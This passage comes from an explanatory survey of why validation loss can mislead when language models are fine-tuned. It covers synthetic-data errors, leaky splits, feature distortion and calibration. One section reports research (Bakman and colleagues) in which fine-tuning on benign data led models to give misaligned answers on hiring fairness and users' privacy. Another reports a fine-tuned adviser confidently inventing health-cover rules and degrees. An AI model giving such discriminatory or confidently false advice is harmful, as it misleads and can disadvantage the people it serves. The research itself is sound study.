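In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved general versions of these results. If every source is equally likely to answer any given question, a model that fits the mixture perfectly and samples from it cannot beat the best source. In the example, sampling from the copy of the scattered generator gives a right answer 70% of the time, the same rate as the generator itself. Choosing the most probable answer can do better, because it works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues tested this with small models trained on human chess games. Models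 trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at around 1500 when they nearly always chose the most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

A model can learn to favor the right answer even when most of the reference answers are wrong, as long as the right one is more common than any single wrong one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated writers each knew 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent errors about the rest. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on their combined text got over 80% of the facts right under greedy decoding, but stayed close to 20% when it sampled in proportion to its probabilities. Abreu and colleagues caution that real people often share misconceptions, and choosing the most common answer does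 not remove those. A dataset generated by a single model is worse still, because that model's misconceptions can appear throughout the data.

However, a model can reproduce errors on new questions only if the errors follow a pattern. If a generator wrongly states in many answers that long residence entitles foreign students to public healthcare, a fine-tuned model can learn to repeat the claim. But a wrong date for one battle gives the model no information about the next battle. Real synthetic data surely contains both kinds of error, and how much of each has to be measured.

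### A study-abroad adviser trained on Gemini's answers

Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, traced a fine-tuned model's errors to its training data. Hosen wanted to build a cheap adviser for students who want to study abroad. Hosen used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to write 2,676 conversations between a student and an adviser, trained on 2,274 of them and kept the other 402 for testing. The training fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 using a rank-16 LoRA adapter with 41.9 million trainable weights. Training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.34 over three passes through the data.

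The conversations went through five automatic checks for things such as format, duplicates and length, but none for factual accuracy. Hosen had also produced the questions by filling templates with random combinations of details, so Gemini answered some questions about things that don't exist, such as a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School.

Hosen then compared the adapter with its base model on 50 of the held-out prompts. BERTScore, which rates how close in meaning two texts are, rose from 0.098 for the base model to 0.161 for the adapter. Gemini wrote the reference texts, so this shows that the adapter's answers had become more like Gemini's. A Claude Sonnet model, judging without knowing which model had written which answer, preferred the base model on 23 prompts and the adapter on 9, with 18 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided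 would occur about one time in fifty. The judge also scored the adapter lower on accuracy, at 1.74 out of 3 against 2.14 for the base model.

For the third comparison, Hosen looked up disputed claims on government and university websites. The judge had given the two models different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, favouring the base model on 16, and Hosen checked the most sensitive of these. The adapter made a confident factual error on four prompts where the base model made none. For example, it wrote that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after at least six months. They are generally not eligible and must hold private cover as a visa condition. The adapter also described how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which offers no such degree. The base model declined or hedged on only two prompts and the adapter on one,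 so refusals do not explain the base model's advantage.

All four kinds of error were already in the training data. One of Gemini's answers said students might be eligible for Medicare after 12 months, and others gave entry requirements for programmes that don't exist. Hosen also had a judge from the same model family examine 40 randomly chosen training answers. It found a clear factual error in 11 (28%) and at least a probable one in 16 (40%). Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

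The adapter repeated those answers with different details, changing 12 months to six and the imaginary medical degree from Oxford to Stanford. This looks like the patterned kind of error, which carries over to new questions. But fine-tuning may instead have taught the model to state specifics confidently whether or not it had any basis for them. In that case, the model might have made new errors even if every training answer had been right.

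Hosen acknowledges that the study used one training run and one judge, with no human scoring. The four errors came from prompts that the judge had already marked as different, so the source check is not fully independent of the judge's verdict, and four cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Hosen also reports training loss rather than validation loss. Validation loss probably fell too, since BERTScore rose on held-out prompts, but the study doesn't include the validation curve needed to confirm this.

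Hosen proposes a decisive test, which nobody appears to have run on this model. The test is to group test prompts by whether the most similar training answers are verifiably right or wrong, then compare the error rates of the base model and the adapter in each group. If the adapter does worse than the base model only near wrong training answers, the training data is the cause. If it also does worse near right ones, something about the fine-tuning itself is causing harm.

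### Lower loss on course solutions, with correctness unmeasured

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do report validation loss in a similar project, *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*. They collected 360 exercises from a university course on control systems, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes stable. They used 270 for training, 36 for validation and 54 for testing, and fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 with three LoRA ranks. ROUGE-L measures how much wording a model's answer shares, in order, with the reference answer.

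| | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, validation loss (nats) | 0.883 | 0.827 | 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, validation loss (nats) | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ROUGE-L gain over base | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROUGE-L gain over base | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.087 |

Raising the adapter rank lowered validation loss at both model sizes and brought the answers closer to the reference solutions. Lu and colleagues did not claim that this made the models better tutors, because nobody had checked whether the formulas and derivations were right. They concluded only that the models had learned the course's language and layout. For example, every reference answer had the heading "Solution". The smaller base model never used that heading, but its rank-8 and rank-16 adapters always did.

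We have no particular reason to think these reference answers were wrong. They came from textbook solutions, and the researchers reviewed them and spot-checked about a fifth of the samples. So the study doesn't provide evidence that bad references did any harm. It does show that even a consistent series of falling losses establishes little when correctness isn't measured.

### Style without facts

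The worry that models pick up a source's style more easily than its knowledge dates back to the first ChatGPT imitations. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. The imitations compared much less favorably on tests of correctness, especially Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

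| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitations trained on broad conversations sounded more like ChatGPT but got worse at the facts. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer did so 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues did not report validation loss, but these changes would be expected to lower it.

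The arithmetic of the 70% generator can't explain this drop, because here the source was better than the student. Long conversations may be poor practice for a test of short factual answers, which would be a failure of premise 3. The gains from factual questions fit that explanation. Gudibande and colleagues also raise the possibility that a small model that learns to reproduce a larger one's answers, without the knowledge behind them, is learning to guess. Hosen's results don't rule this out.

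### True answers that the model did not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea using only true reference answers. They used short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on equally sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

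The more unknown facts the fine-tuning set contained, the fewer test questions the model answered correctly. Accuracy fell further with longer training, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy was 37.5% at the best checkpoint and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Most of that loss came from questions the model used to get right. On facts it had answered reliably before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best checkpoint to 55.8%.

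So premise 2 is too weak, since training on a true answer can still make the model worse. Checking facts against outside sources won't always be enough either, because all of these examples would pass. Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy rather than loss, so their results don't show whether validation loss would have revealed the problem.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 but proposed a different cause. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts in it. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set had only known facts. Gekhman and colleagues had suspected that the model was learning a general habit of answering without a basis, since the harm spread to kinds of question not in the training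 data. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching models invented facts. Facts about things with realistic names caused substantial forgetting, but facts about random strings of characters caused almost none, even when there were a million. A general habit of guessing should have done similar damage in both cases, so they conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

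Another follow-up, *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), found that LLaMA-3 models answered factual questions best after 240 training examples and often got worse with more. With 1,920 examples, the results depended heavily on how well the model already knew the facts in those examples.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the dataset that Franklin used for TinyLlama. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to a comparison set 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8% for the base model. Accuracy on a held-out set of facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% by the end of training. The drop is small, but it fits the pattern that Hosen and Gudibande found with larger effects, in which answers look better but are less reliable.

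### Checking the answers or finding a better source

Hosen recommends removing wrong answers before training but did not try it. The most direct evidence on whether this would help comes from Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about programming, finance, health or law, in which between 10% and 90% of the answers were correct. A judge model then scored each version on 100 new questions per subject. Performance improved with the share of correct answers and was much more reliable once at least half were correct. The base model still beat nearly every fine-tuned version.

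That is decent evidence that very bad data does harm, but weak evidence about the more usual case of a few errors among mostly good answers. In their abstract, Ouyang and colleagues describe a dramatic loss of performance when 10–25% of the data is wrong, but in their results section they call the effect insignificant. They also never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data. Their graphs use the untouched base model as the point for 100% correct, so the study can't show whether perfect checking would have made fine-tuning worthwhile. GPT-4o already scored between 96% and 100%, so it had little room to improve.

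A better generator should also help, and it did in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Back and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on questions and answers that either GPT-4.1 or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had written about recent research papers. A judge model consistently scored the adapters trained on GPT-4.1's data higher. They attribute the gain to more accurate, logical and complete training examples, but they did not separate these qualities, so some of it may come from better coverage of the papers. Their generators also had a source text to work from, while Gemini in Hosen's study did not, and that difference may matter as much as the choice of generator.

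When the reference answers are true but new to the model, the remedy is to filter them out of the training set. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, accuracy barely changed at the best checkpoint, and most of the later decline disappeared. They also tried keeping the questions and changing the answers to "I don't know". With a training set in which half the facts were new to the model, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, so over the whole test, right answers fell from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. This model is worse on task correctness, though a student asking about health cover would probably prefer it.

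Filtering out new facts isn't an option when the fine-tuning is meant to teach them. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model learned nearly as many new facts, and the drop on old ones shrank from about 15 points to about 2. In their Alpaca test, the self-distilled model scored 85.2% on held-out facts, above the base model's 82.0%, and the judge preferred its answers no less often.

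Developers who can't check a whole training set can still check the validation split, which is usually much smaller, and compute the loss separately on right and wrong reference answers. With the consistent generator in the worked example, loss on the wrong answers would fall from 1.33 to 0.01 nats, which would show the developer that the model is learning the generator's mistakes.

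## When validation examples differ from the real task

Premise 3, that validation examples resemble the intended use, can be false even when every reference answer is right. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model that receives two kinds of message, routine requests and disputes. Routine requests make up 95% of the validation split but only 40% of real messages. Fine-tuning makes the model better at routine requests and worse at disputes.

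| | Routine requests | Disputes | Validation split | Real messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before (nats) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss after (nats) | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| Right answers before | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers after | 80% | 40% | 78% | 56% |

Validation loss more than halves, but the model answers fewer real messages correctly. Measuring correctness on the validation split would not reveal this, because correctness rises there too. A developer who knows the real proportions can compute the loss on each kind of message separately and weight each loss by that kind's share of real use, which gives an average loss of 1.12. But if the split contains no disputes, no calculation on it can show that the model got worse at them.

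### What a random split shares with the training data

Developers often make a validation split by shuffling a dataset and setting aside a random tenth. Suppose a program has produced 10,000 arithmetic problems by filling each of 50 templates with 200 sets of names and numbers. After a random split, each template has about 180 problems in the training set and 20 in the validation split. Validation loss then measures how well the model handles new names and numbers in sentences it has seen in training. To measure how well it handles new sentences, the developer could set aside five whole templates instead.

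Synthetic examples usually share more than their templates. In Hosen's study-abroad data, Gemini wrote both the training and test conversations from the same templates. Splitting by template would have removed the template overlap, but a model could still have lowered its loss on the test conversations by learning Gemini's usual phrasing of advice.

The effect of the split depends on the data. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort purchase records into categories. Its accuracy was 43.8% with a random split. But many records recur word for word, and the model scored 54.0% on items whose text was in the training set and only 29.6% on new ones. Putting all copies of an item on the same side of the split lowered overall accuracy to 40.4%, and splitting by supplier lowered it to 32.6%.

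Random splits inflate scores by different amounts for different models, so a reader can't correct a score by a fixed amount. In the same study, a method that copies the category of the most similar training item lost 8.6 points when duplicates stayed on the same side of the split, while DistilBERT lost 3.4. A leaky split can also change which model looks best. *Refnd* (2026) compared a linear model with a larger neural network on biological sequences. With a random split, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.664 for the network and 0.599 for the linear model. When related sequences stayed on the same side, both scored about 0.51, with the linear model slightly ahead.

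Splitting by template isn't always enough, because several templates can come from one original question. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates at up to three levels of difficulty. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used some of these templates as a pilot to predict how precise a larger evaluation would be, and used the rest to check the predictions. In its first split, no template was in both sets, but most of the pilot's original questions were also in the other set as templates of a different difficulty. Splitting by original question instead showed that one of the paper's statistical corrections performed less well than it had appeared to.

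Stricter splits leave fewer independent examples. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested an agent that answers business questions from a database, and kept each family of templates on one side of the split. As a result, all 16 ambiguous questions in its test set came from two families, both about online shopping. The test set included no family in which a term had two possible definitions, so it never exercised the agent's main way of handling ambiguity.

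Which set gets the new templates also matters. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025), training and validation share three sentence templates and the test set uses three others. The test is therefore a fair check on new wording, but a developer who picks settings on the validation set is still picking them for the old wording. *ReasonSTL* (2026), on translating plain-language requirements into formal logic, has a more informative design. It has a random split, a split that keeps some scenarios out of training, and about 200 requirements that people wrote without the templates. A model that does well on the random split but badly on the human-written requirements has probably learned the templates better than the task.

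### Shortcuts and underspecification

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a cue that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. For example, a model might judge whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether they share most of their words. This often works, but it fails on "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor", which share every word even though neither follows from the other. If the validation split contains few such pairs, a model that uses the shortcut can still get a very low loss.

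Synthetic data can make shortcuts more effective. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) found that 50% of real patent texts name one of the categories they might belong to, compared with 79–91% of synthetic ones. A model that just looked for category names would do better on synthetic validation texts than on real patents. This is only a possible shortcut, because the study also found that overlap with category names did not by itself explain which categories gained from the synthetic data.

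Underspecification is a broader problem that can occur with or without shortcuts. The training data and validation split do not determine which of many possible models training will produce. These models fit the validation split about equally well but behave differently on other data, so validation loss can't be used to tell which one will work in practice.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) is an example. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The training set, Psych-101, covers 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. The in-distribution test used new participants in those experiments, and the out-of-distribution test used 18 experiments absent from the training set. Both tests measured loss on the choices people actually made, so there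 was no right or wrong answer.

| | New participants, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best base model, Qwen3-14B (nats) | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Eight comparable fine-tuned models (nats) | 0.509–0.537 | 0.788–1.033 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat the best base model | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On familiar experiments, the eight comparable models were within 0.028 nats of one another. On new experiments the spread was 0.244 nats, almost nine times as wide. Larger models did much better on new experiments, so choosing one of the smallest to save money would probably be a mistake, though it might seem reasonable from the results on familiar experiments alone. The in-distribution test kept each participant's whole session on one side of the split, but the same experiments appeared on both sides.

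The last row compares each fine-tuned model with the best base model of any size, so it doesn't show that eleven models got worse at predicting choices in new experiments. A fine-tuned model with 135 million weights could easily improve on its own base model and still score below a base model with 14 billion. Some of the smaller models also had short context windows, which cut off part of the longer sessions. The spread among the eight comparable models is better evidence, since their context windows were the same length.

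Oh and Gobet also tested whether the models had learned shortcuts. Critics of an earlier model trained on the same data had suggested that it mostly continued patterns in each participant's past choices. Oh and Gobet removed parts of the prompt and measured how much of the model's advantage over chance remained:

R = (ln k − loss with parts removed) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance. Removing the instructions left R at 0.84. Replacing what participants saw, and the feedback they received, with vague placeholders lowered it to −0.12, and keeping only the past choices lowered it to −0.26. So the models depended on the content of the experiments, which is decent evidence against the simplest shortcut explanations. It also means that a model can use sensible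 information in familiar experiments and still do badly on new ones.

### Feature distortion in a two-layer model

One explanation of how fine-tuning can cause such failures comes from research on image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained network. Linear probing trains only a new output layer, or head, and leaves the network's internal features unchanged. Full fine-tuning trains the head and the features together.

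They analysed a model with two linear layers, which makes the prediction

f(x) = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns the input x into features, and the vector v is the head. For a training example with target y and squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to B is

−2(y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ

Each training step therefore changes B by a multiple of v xᵀ. If an input u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu is always zero, so the features Bu stay as they were in pretraining. But the head adapts to the altered features of the training inputs, so it no longer fits the features of u.

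For example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head only needs to multiply this feature by 2, but its multiplier starts at 0. In every training and validation example, x₂ is 0.

| | b₁ | b₂ | v | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | | | | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
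| Full fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

Under full fine-tuning, b₁ and v grow together. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends when b₁ is about 1.60 and v is about 1.25, which gives a product of 2. The weight b₂ never changes because x₂ is always 0 in the training inputs. The head weight v stops well short of the correct value of 2 because the larger b₁ makes up the difference on those inputs. Both methods reach a validation loss of zero, but only linear probing gives the right output for (0, 1).

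Early stopping can't fix this example, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and stopping sooner leaves the output for (0, 1) even further from 2. Using linear probing to set the head v to 2 before fine-tuning does fix it, because the training error is then zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues proved general versions of both results for linear models, and proposed linear probing followed by full fine-tuning as a practical remedy.

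They then tested real networks on ten distribution shifts. In one, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. In another, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

| | Average accuracy, in-distribution | Average accuracy, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
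| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A developer choosing between full fine-tuning and linear probing by in-distribution accuracy would have picked full fine-tuning, which was seven points less accurate out of distribution. Linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten out-of-distribution tests. The two exceptions were datasets that other researchers had built to closely imitate the original, which fits the theory. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the out-of-distribution test raised full fine-tuning's accuracy there only slightly, to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

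The evidence that distorted features caused the drop is less direct. On one dataset, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved during full fine-tuning. The average was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution images, a gap of only about 13%, whereas in the linear model some features don't move at all. The success of the two-step method is stronger evidence, because the theory predicted it and the method moved features about a twentieth as far as full fine-tuning did.

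It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues attached a new head with random weights, so they had no working base model to compare with. Language models usually keep their pretrained output layer, which is a sensible starting point. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about two later studies in which fine-tuned language models did well on out-of-distribution tests. The linear model is best understood as a proof that a perfect validation loss can coexist with damage elsewhere, and that this damage can exist from the start of training.

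### Intact features and miscalibrated outputs

A model's features may also stay intact or improve during fine-tuning while its answers get worse. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that already recognised many classes and fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new style, such as sketches. They then tested the models on all the classes in the new style. On two variants of ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes in the fine-tuning data but fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the absent classes.

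To find the cause, they split the probability of an absent class c into two factors:

p(c | x) = p(absent | x) × p(c | absent, x)

The first factor is the total probability the model gives to the absent classes, and the second is how it divides that probability among them. Only the first factor got worse. When its choices were limited to the absent classes, the model did better than before fine-tuning. Nearly all of its new errors came from giving too much probability to the classes it had just been fine-tuned on.

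A second test ignored the output layer and assigned each image to the class whose average features were closest to the image's own. On the ImageNet variants, accuracy on absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after, so the features themselves had become more useful.

If the ability is intact, a simple correction should recover it, and adding one constant to the scores of all absent classes mostly did. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change how the model ranks its answers. The constant is hard to choose without examples of the absent classes. One method that used only the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on them from 3.5% to 30.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Another raised it to 54.0%, but accuracy on the practised classes fell from 81.3% to 60.1%.

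Mai and colleagues were responding to a different study, and their results don't contradict Kumar's. Kumar and colleagues tested familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, while Mai and colleagues tested classes that were absent from the fine-tuning data but shared its style. It makes sense that fine-tuning on sketches of dogs would improve a network's features for sketches of trucks, but it is much less obvious that it would help with photographs. The benefit also depended on the training method. It was robust with plain gradient descent, but with Adam, a close relative of the usual choice for language models, it appeared only when the learning rate was low enough.

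Fine-tuning can make a language model forget something or only stop it from outputting what it knows, and the two kinds of damage call for different repairs. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to forward messages to five departments, and it stops suggesting a sixth that the base model could identify. The developer could remove the five departments from the options and see whether the model picks the sixth over other plausible ones. If it does, the knowledge is probably still there and correcting the output might be enough; otherwise, the model may have forgotten something.

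### Good answers in the wrong setting

A fine-tuned model can also carry a habit from a setting where it is appropriate to one where it is not. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) call this context confusion in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, where "aligned" means in keeping with human values and social norms. They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 questions and answers about topics such as animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal, then asked the models questions about people, including some about fairness at work. A judge model classed 0.6–3.4% of the answers as misaligned before fine-tuning and 29.2–51.1% after.

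The same thing happened, less strongly, with privacy. After training on examples where it is right to keep or share data, such as research data that others need to reproduce a result, the models gave bad advice about users' personal data more often, and the misaligned share rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. In a third test, on physical safety, the misaligned share rose from about 7% to 17–18% for two of the models. The other two already had high rates, which rose by up to 6.3 percentage points.

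A validation split from the same source would contain more questions about breeding, where the new habit gives good answers. Bakman and colleagues did not report validation loss, but loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 0.94. Checking the answers for errors, as in premise 2, would not help either, because the researchers had already removed the few training examples that the judge considered misaligned.

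General safety tests would probably have missed the problem too. On three broad sets of safety questions, the models trained on animal breeding gave misaligned answers less than 4% of the time. Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. Adding just 50 good answers about users' privacy brought the privacy problem down to roughly its original level, but a developer would have to test the right setting to know those answers were needed.

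These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning causes harm. A model wrote the training and test questions in matching pairs, and another made the test questions harder. Rewording the test questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above the base models' rates. Bakman and colleagues also looked for the effect in Dolly, an existing fine-tuning dataset. They picked out 391 examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers about which groups of job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

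The proposed mechanism is that the base model represents the two kinds of question in similar ways, and fine-tuning shifts both in a similar direction. This is almost the reverse of feature distortion in Kumar's linear model, where the problem comes from inputs whose features stay fixed while the head changes. Adding the average shift directly to the base model's representations made the model give more misaligned answers, which suggests that the shift is a cause. Training models to represent the two kinds of question less similarly usually reduced misalignment substantially. But training loss then fell only to 1.32 instead of 0.94, so some of the improvement may have come from learning less of the habit.

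### Choosing better validation data

If a random split represents the intended use poorly, the obvious remedy is to build a validation set that represents it better. Some of the clearest evidence that this can work comes from pretraining, in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian technology company Yandex. To predict the best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step) for a large model, Yandex trained many smaller ones and at first judged them by their loss on documents held out from the training data.

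To check the prediction, Yandex halved the recommended batch size and adjusted the learning rate to match. If the recommendation had been right, this should not have helped. But the new settings did significantly better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 48. At the 5% threshold, about three of those 11 differences could be due to chance, but the ten-to-one split suggests a small, real improvement.

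Yandex then measured how well rankings of models by loss agreed with rankings by average benchmark score, using several kinds of validation data.

| Validation data | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web documents | 87% |
| Benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If the score is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, 42% is slightly worse than chance. The higher figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Yandex chose the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks, and loss on benchmark data should be related to benchmark scores. Still, the models were the same in every row, so the differences came from the choice of validation data. Switching to the new sets also raised the recommended learning rate by about 60%.

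*SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way to build such data. A language model first reads benchmark questions and extracts the concepts and kinds of reasoning they require, such as the concept of inflation for an economics question. A search then finds web pages about each concept, and a second model discards irrelevant pages. The first model rewrites the rest into new explanations, questions and worked solutions. This produced 86,102 texts in six areas, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

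For each area, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its loss on these texts. For general knowledge, they also tried two simpler kinds of validation data. The typical (root mean square) errors were about 2.6 percentage points with the full method, 4.8 with the unmodified web pages, and 8.5 with the benchmark questions and their correct answers. Surprisingly, the benchmark's own questions gave the worst predictions, possibly because loss on them depends heavily on how familiar a model is with their format.

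This seems to conflict with Yandex's 93% for benchmark data, possibly because Yandex compared its own models, while Sun and colleagues compared models from many developers, which had different training data and split text into different tokens. Benchmark questions may be good enough for choosing between similar models but misleading for comparing unrelated ones. A developer comparing fine-tuned versions of one model is closer to Yandex's situation.

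Loss on the new texts also tracked benchmark performance more consistently when the training data changed. Sun and colleagues trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and increased the share of synthetic text halfway through. Loss on ordinary validation data jumped relative to benchmark performance, so the same loss no longer indicated the same ability. The relationship between SuperValid loss and benchmark performance stayed much the same. This result is relevant to fine-tuning, which also changes the training data abruptly, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Yandex tested whether their validation sets can reveal when fine-tuning has made a model worse than its base.

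Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their validation texts depend on the benchmarks they started from, so gaps in the benchmarks can carry over. The texts may also favor some models, which is a risk with other synthetic data too. A Qwen3 model wrote them, and Qwen3 models were among those compared, so those models' loss might be low partly because the phrasing resembles their own.

A developer with a narrow task may need only a few hundred real questions and a way to check the answers. This tests the intended use directly and avoids the problems with loss. The main limitation is precision. By Miller's formula, 200 questions give a standard error of about 3.5 points when 60% of answers are right, which is precise enough to detect a ten-point drop but not a three-point one. Validation loss on a well-chosen set is still useful for smaller differences, provided the developer has checked that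 changes in loss track changes in correctness.

### Whether one out-of-distribution test predicts another

Developers often can't get questions from the real task, so they substitute another out-of-distribution test. This assumes that a model that does well on one unfamiliar dataset will do well on others. Boglioni and colleagues tested this assumption on eight datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, or for a closely related task. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with LoRA on up to 128 examples from one dataset and measured accuracy on all eight. The table shows results for the largest model of each family after training on SNLI. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

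| | SNLI (in-distribution) | MNLI | SciTail | RTE | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 70.7% | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 69.6% |

OPT did well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. Testing it only on MNLI would therefore have overstated how well it had learned the task. OPT and OLMo2 have in-distribution scores only two points apart, but OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail and 20 points lower on PAWS. The better choice for a developer depends on which of these tests is more like the real task.

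Boglioni and colleagues also followed each model through training. Accuracy on different tests often rises together simply because the model is getting better at the task as a whole. To remove this effect, they predicted each checkpoint's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy, and looked at what was left over:

leftover = actual accuracy − accuracy predicted from the in-distribution score

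They then checked whether a checkpoint that did better than expected on one test also did better than expected on another. Sometimes it did, and sometimes it did worse. The same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. Each setting had only three training runs, and OPT stayed so close to 50% on several tests that there was little real variation to compare. The study also covers only one kind of task. But the large gaps in the table don't depend on the residuals, and they make a single out-of-distribution test a risky substitute for questions from the intended use.

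## When validation loss ranks fine-tuned models correctly

A developer who has chosen a model and a dataset may still try dozens of combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings. Premise 4 is that validation loss ranks the resulting models correctly. This can hold even where premise 5 fails, because learning the dataset's format and phrasing lowers the loss of every fine-tuned model by about the same amount, and most of that reduction cancels when the developer compares them.

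Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Lower loss should go with higher correctness, so the ideal correlation between them is −1.

### 224 fine-tuned models on four customer tasks

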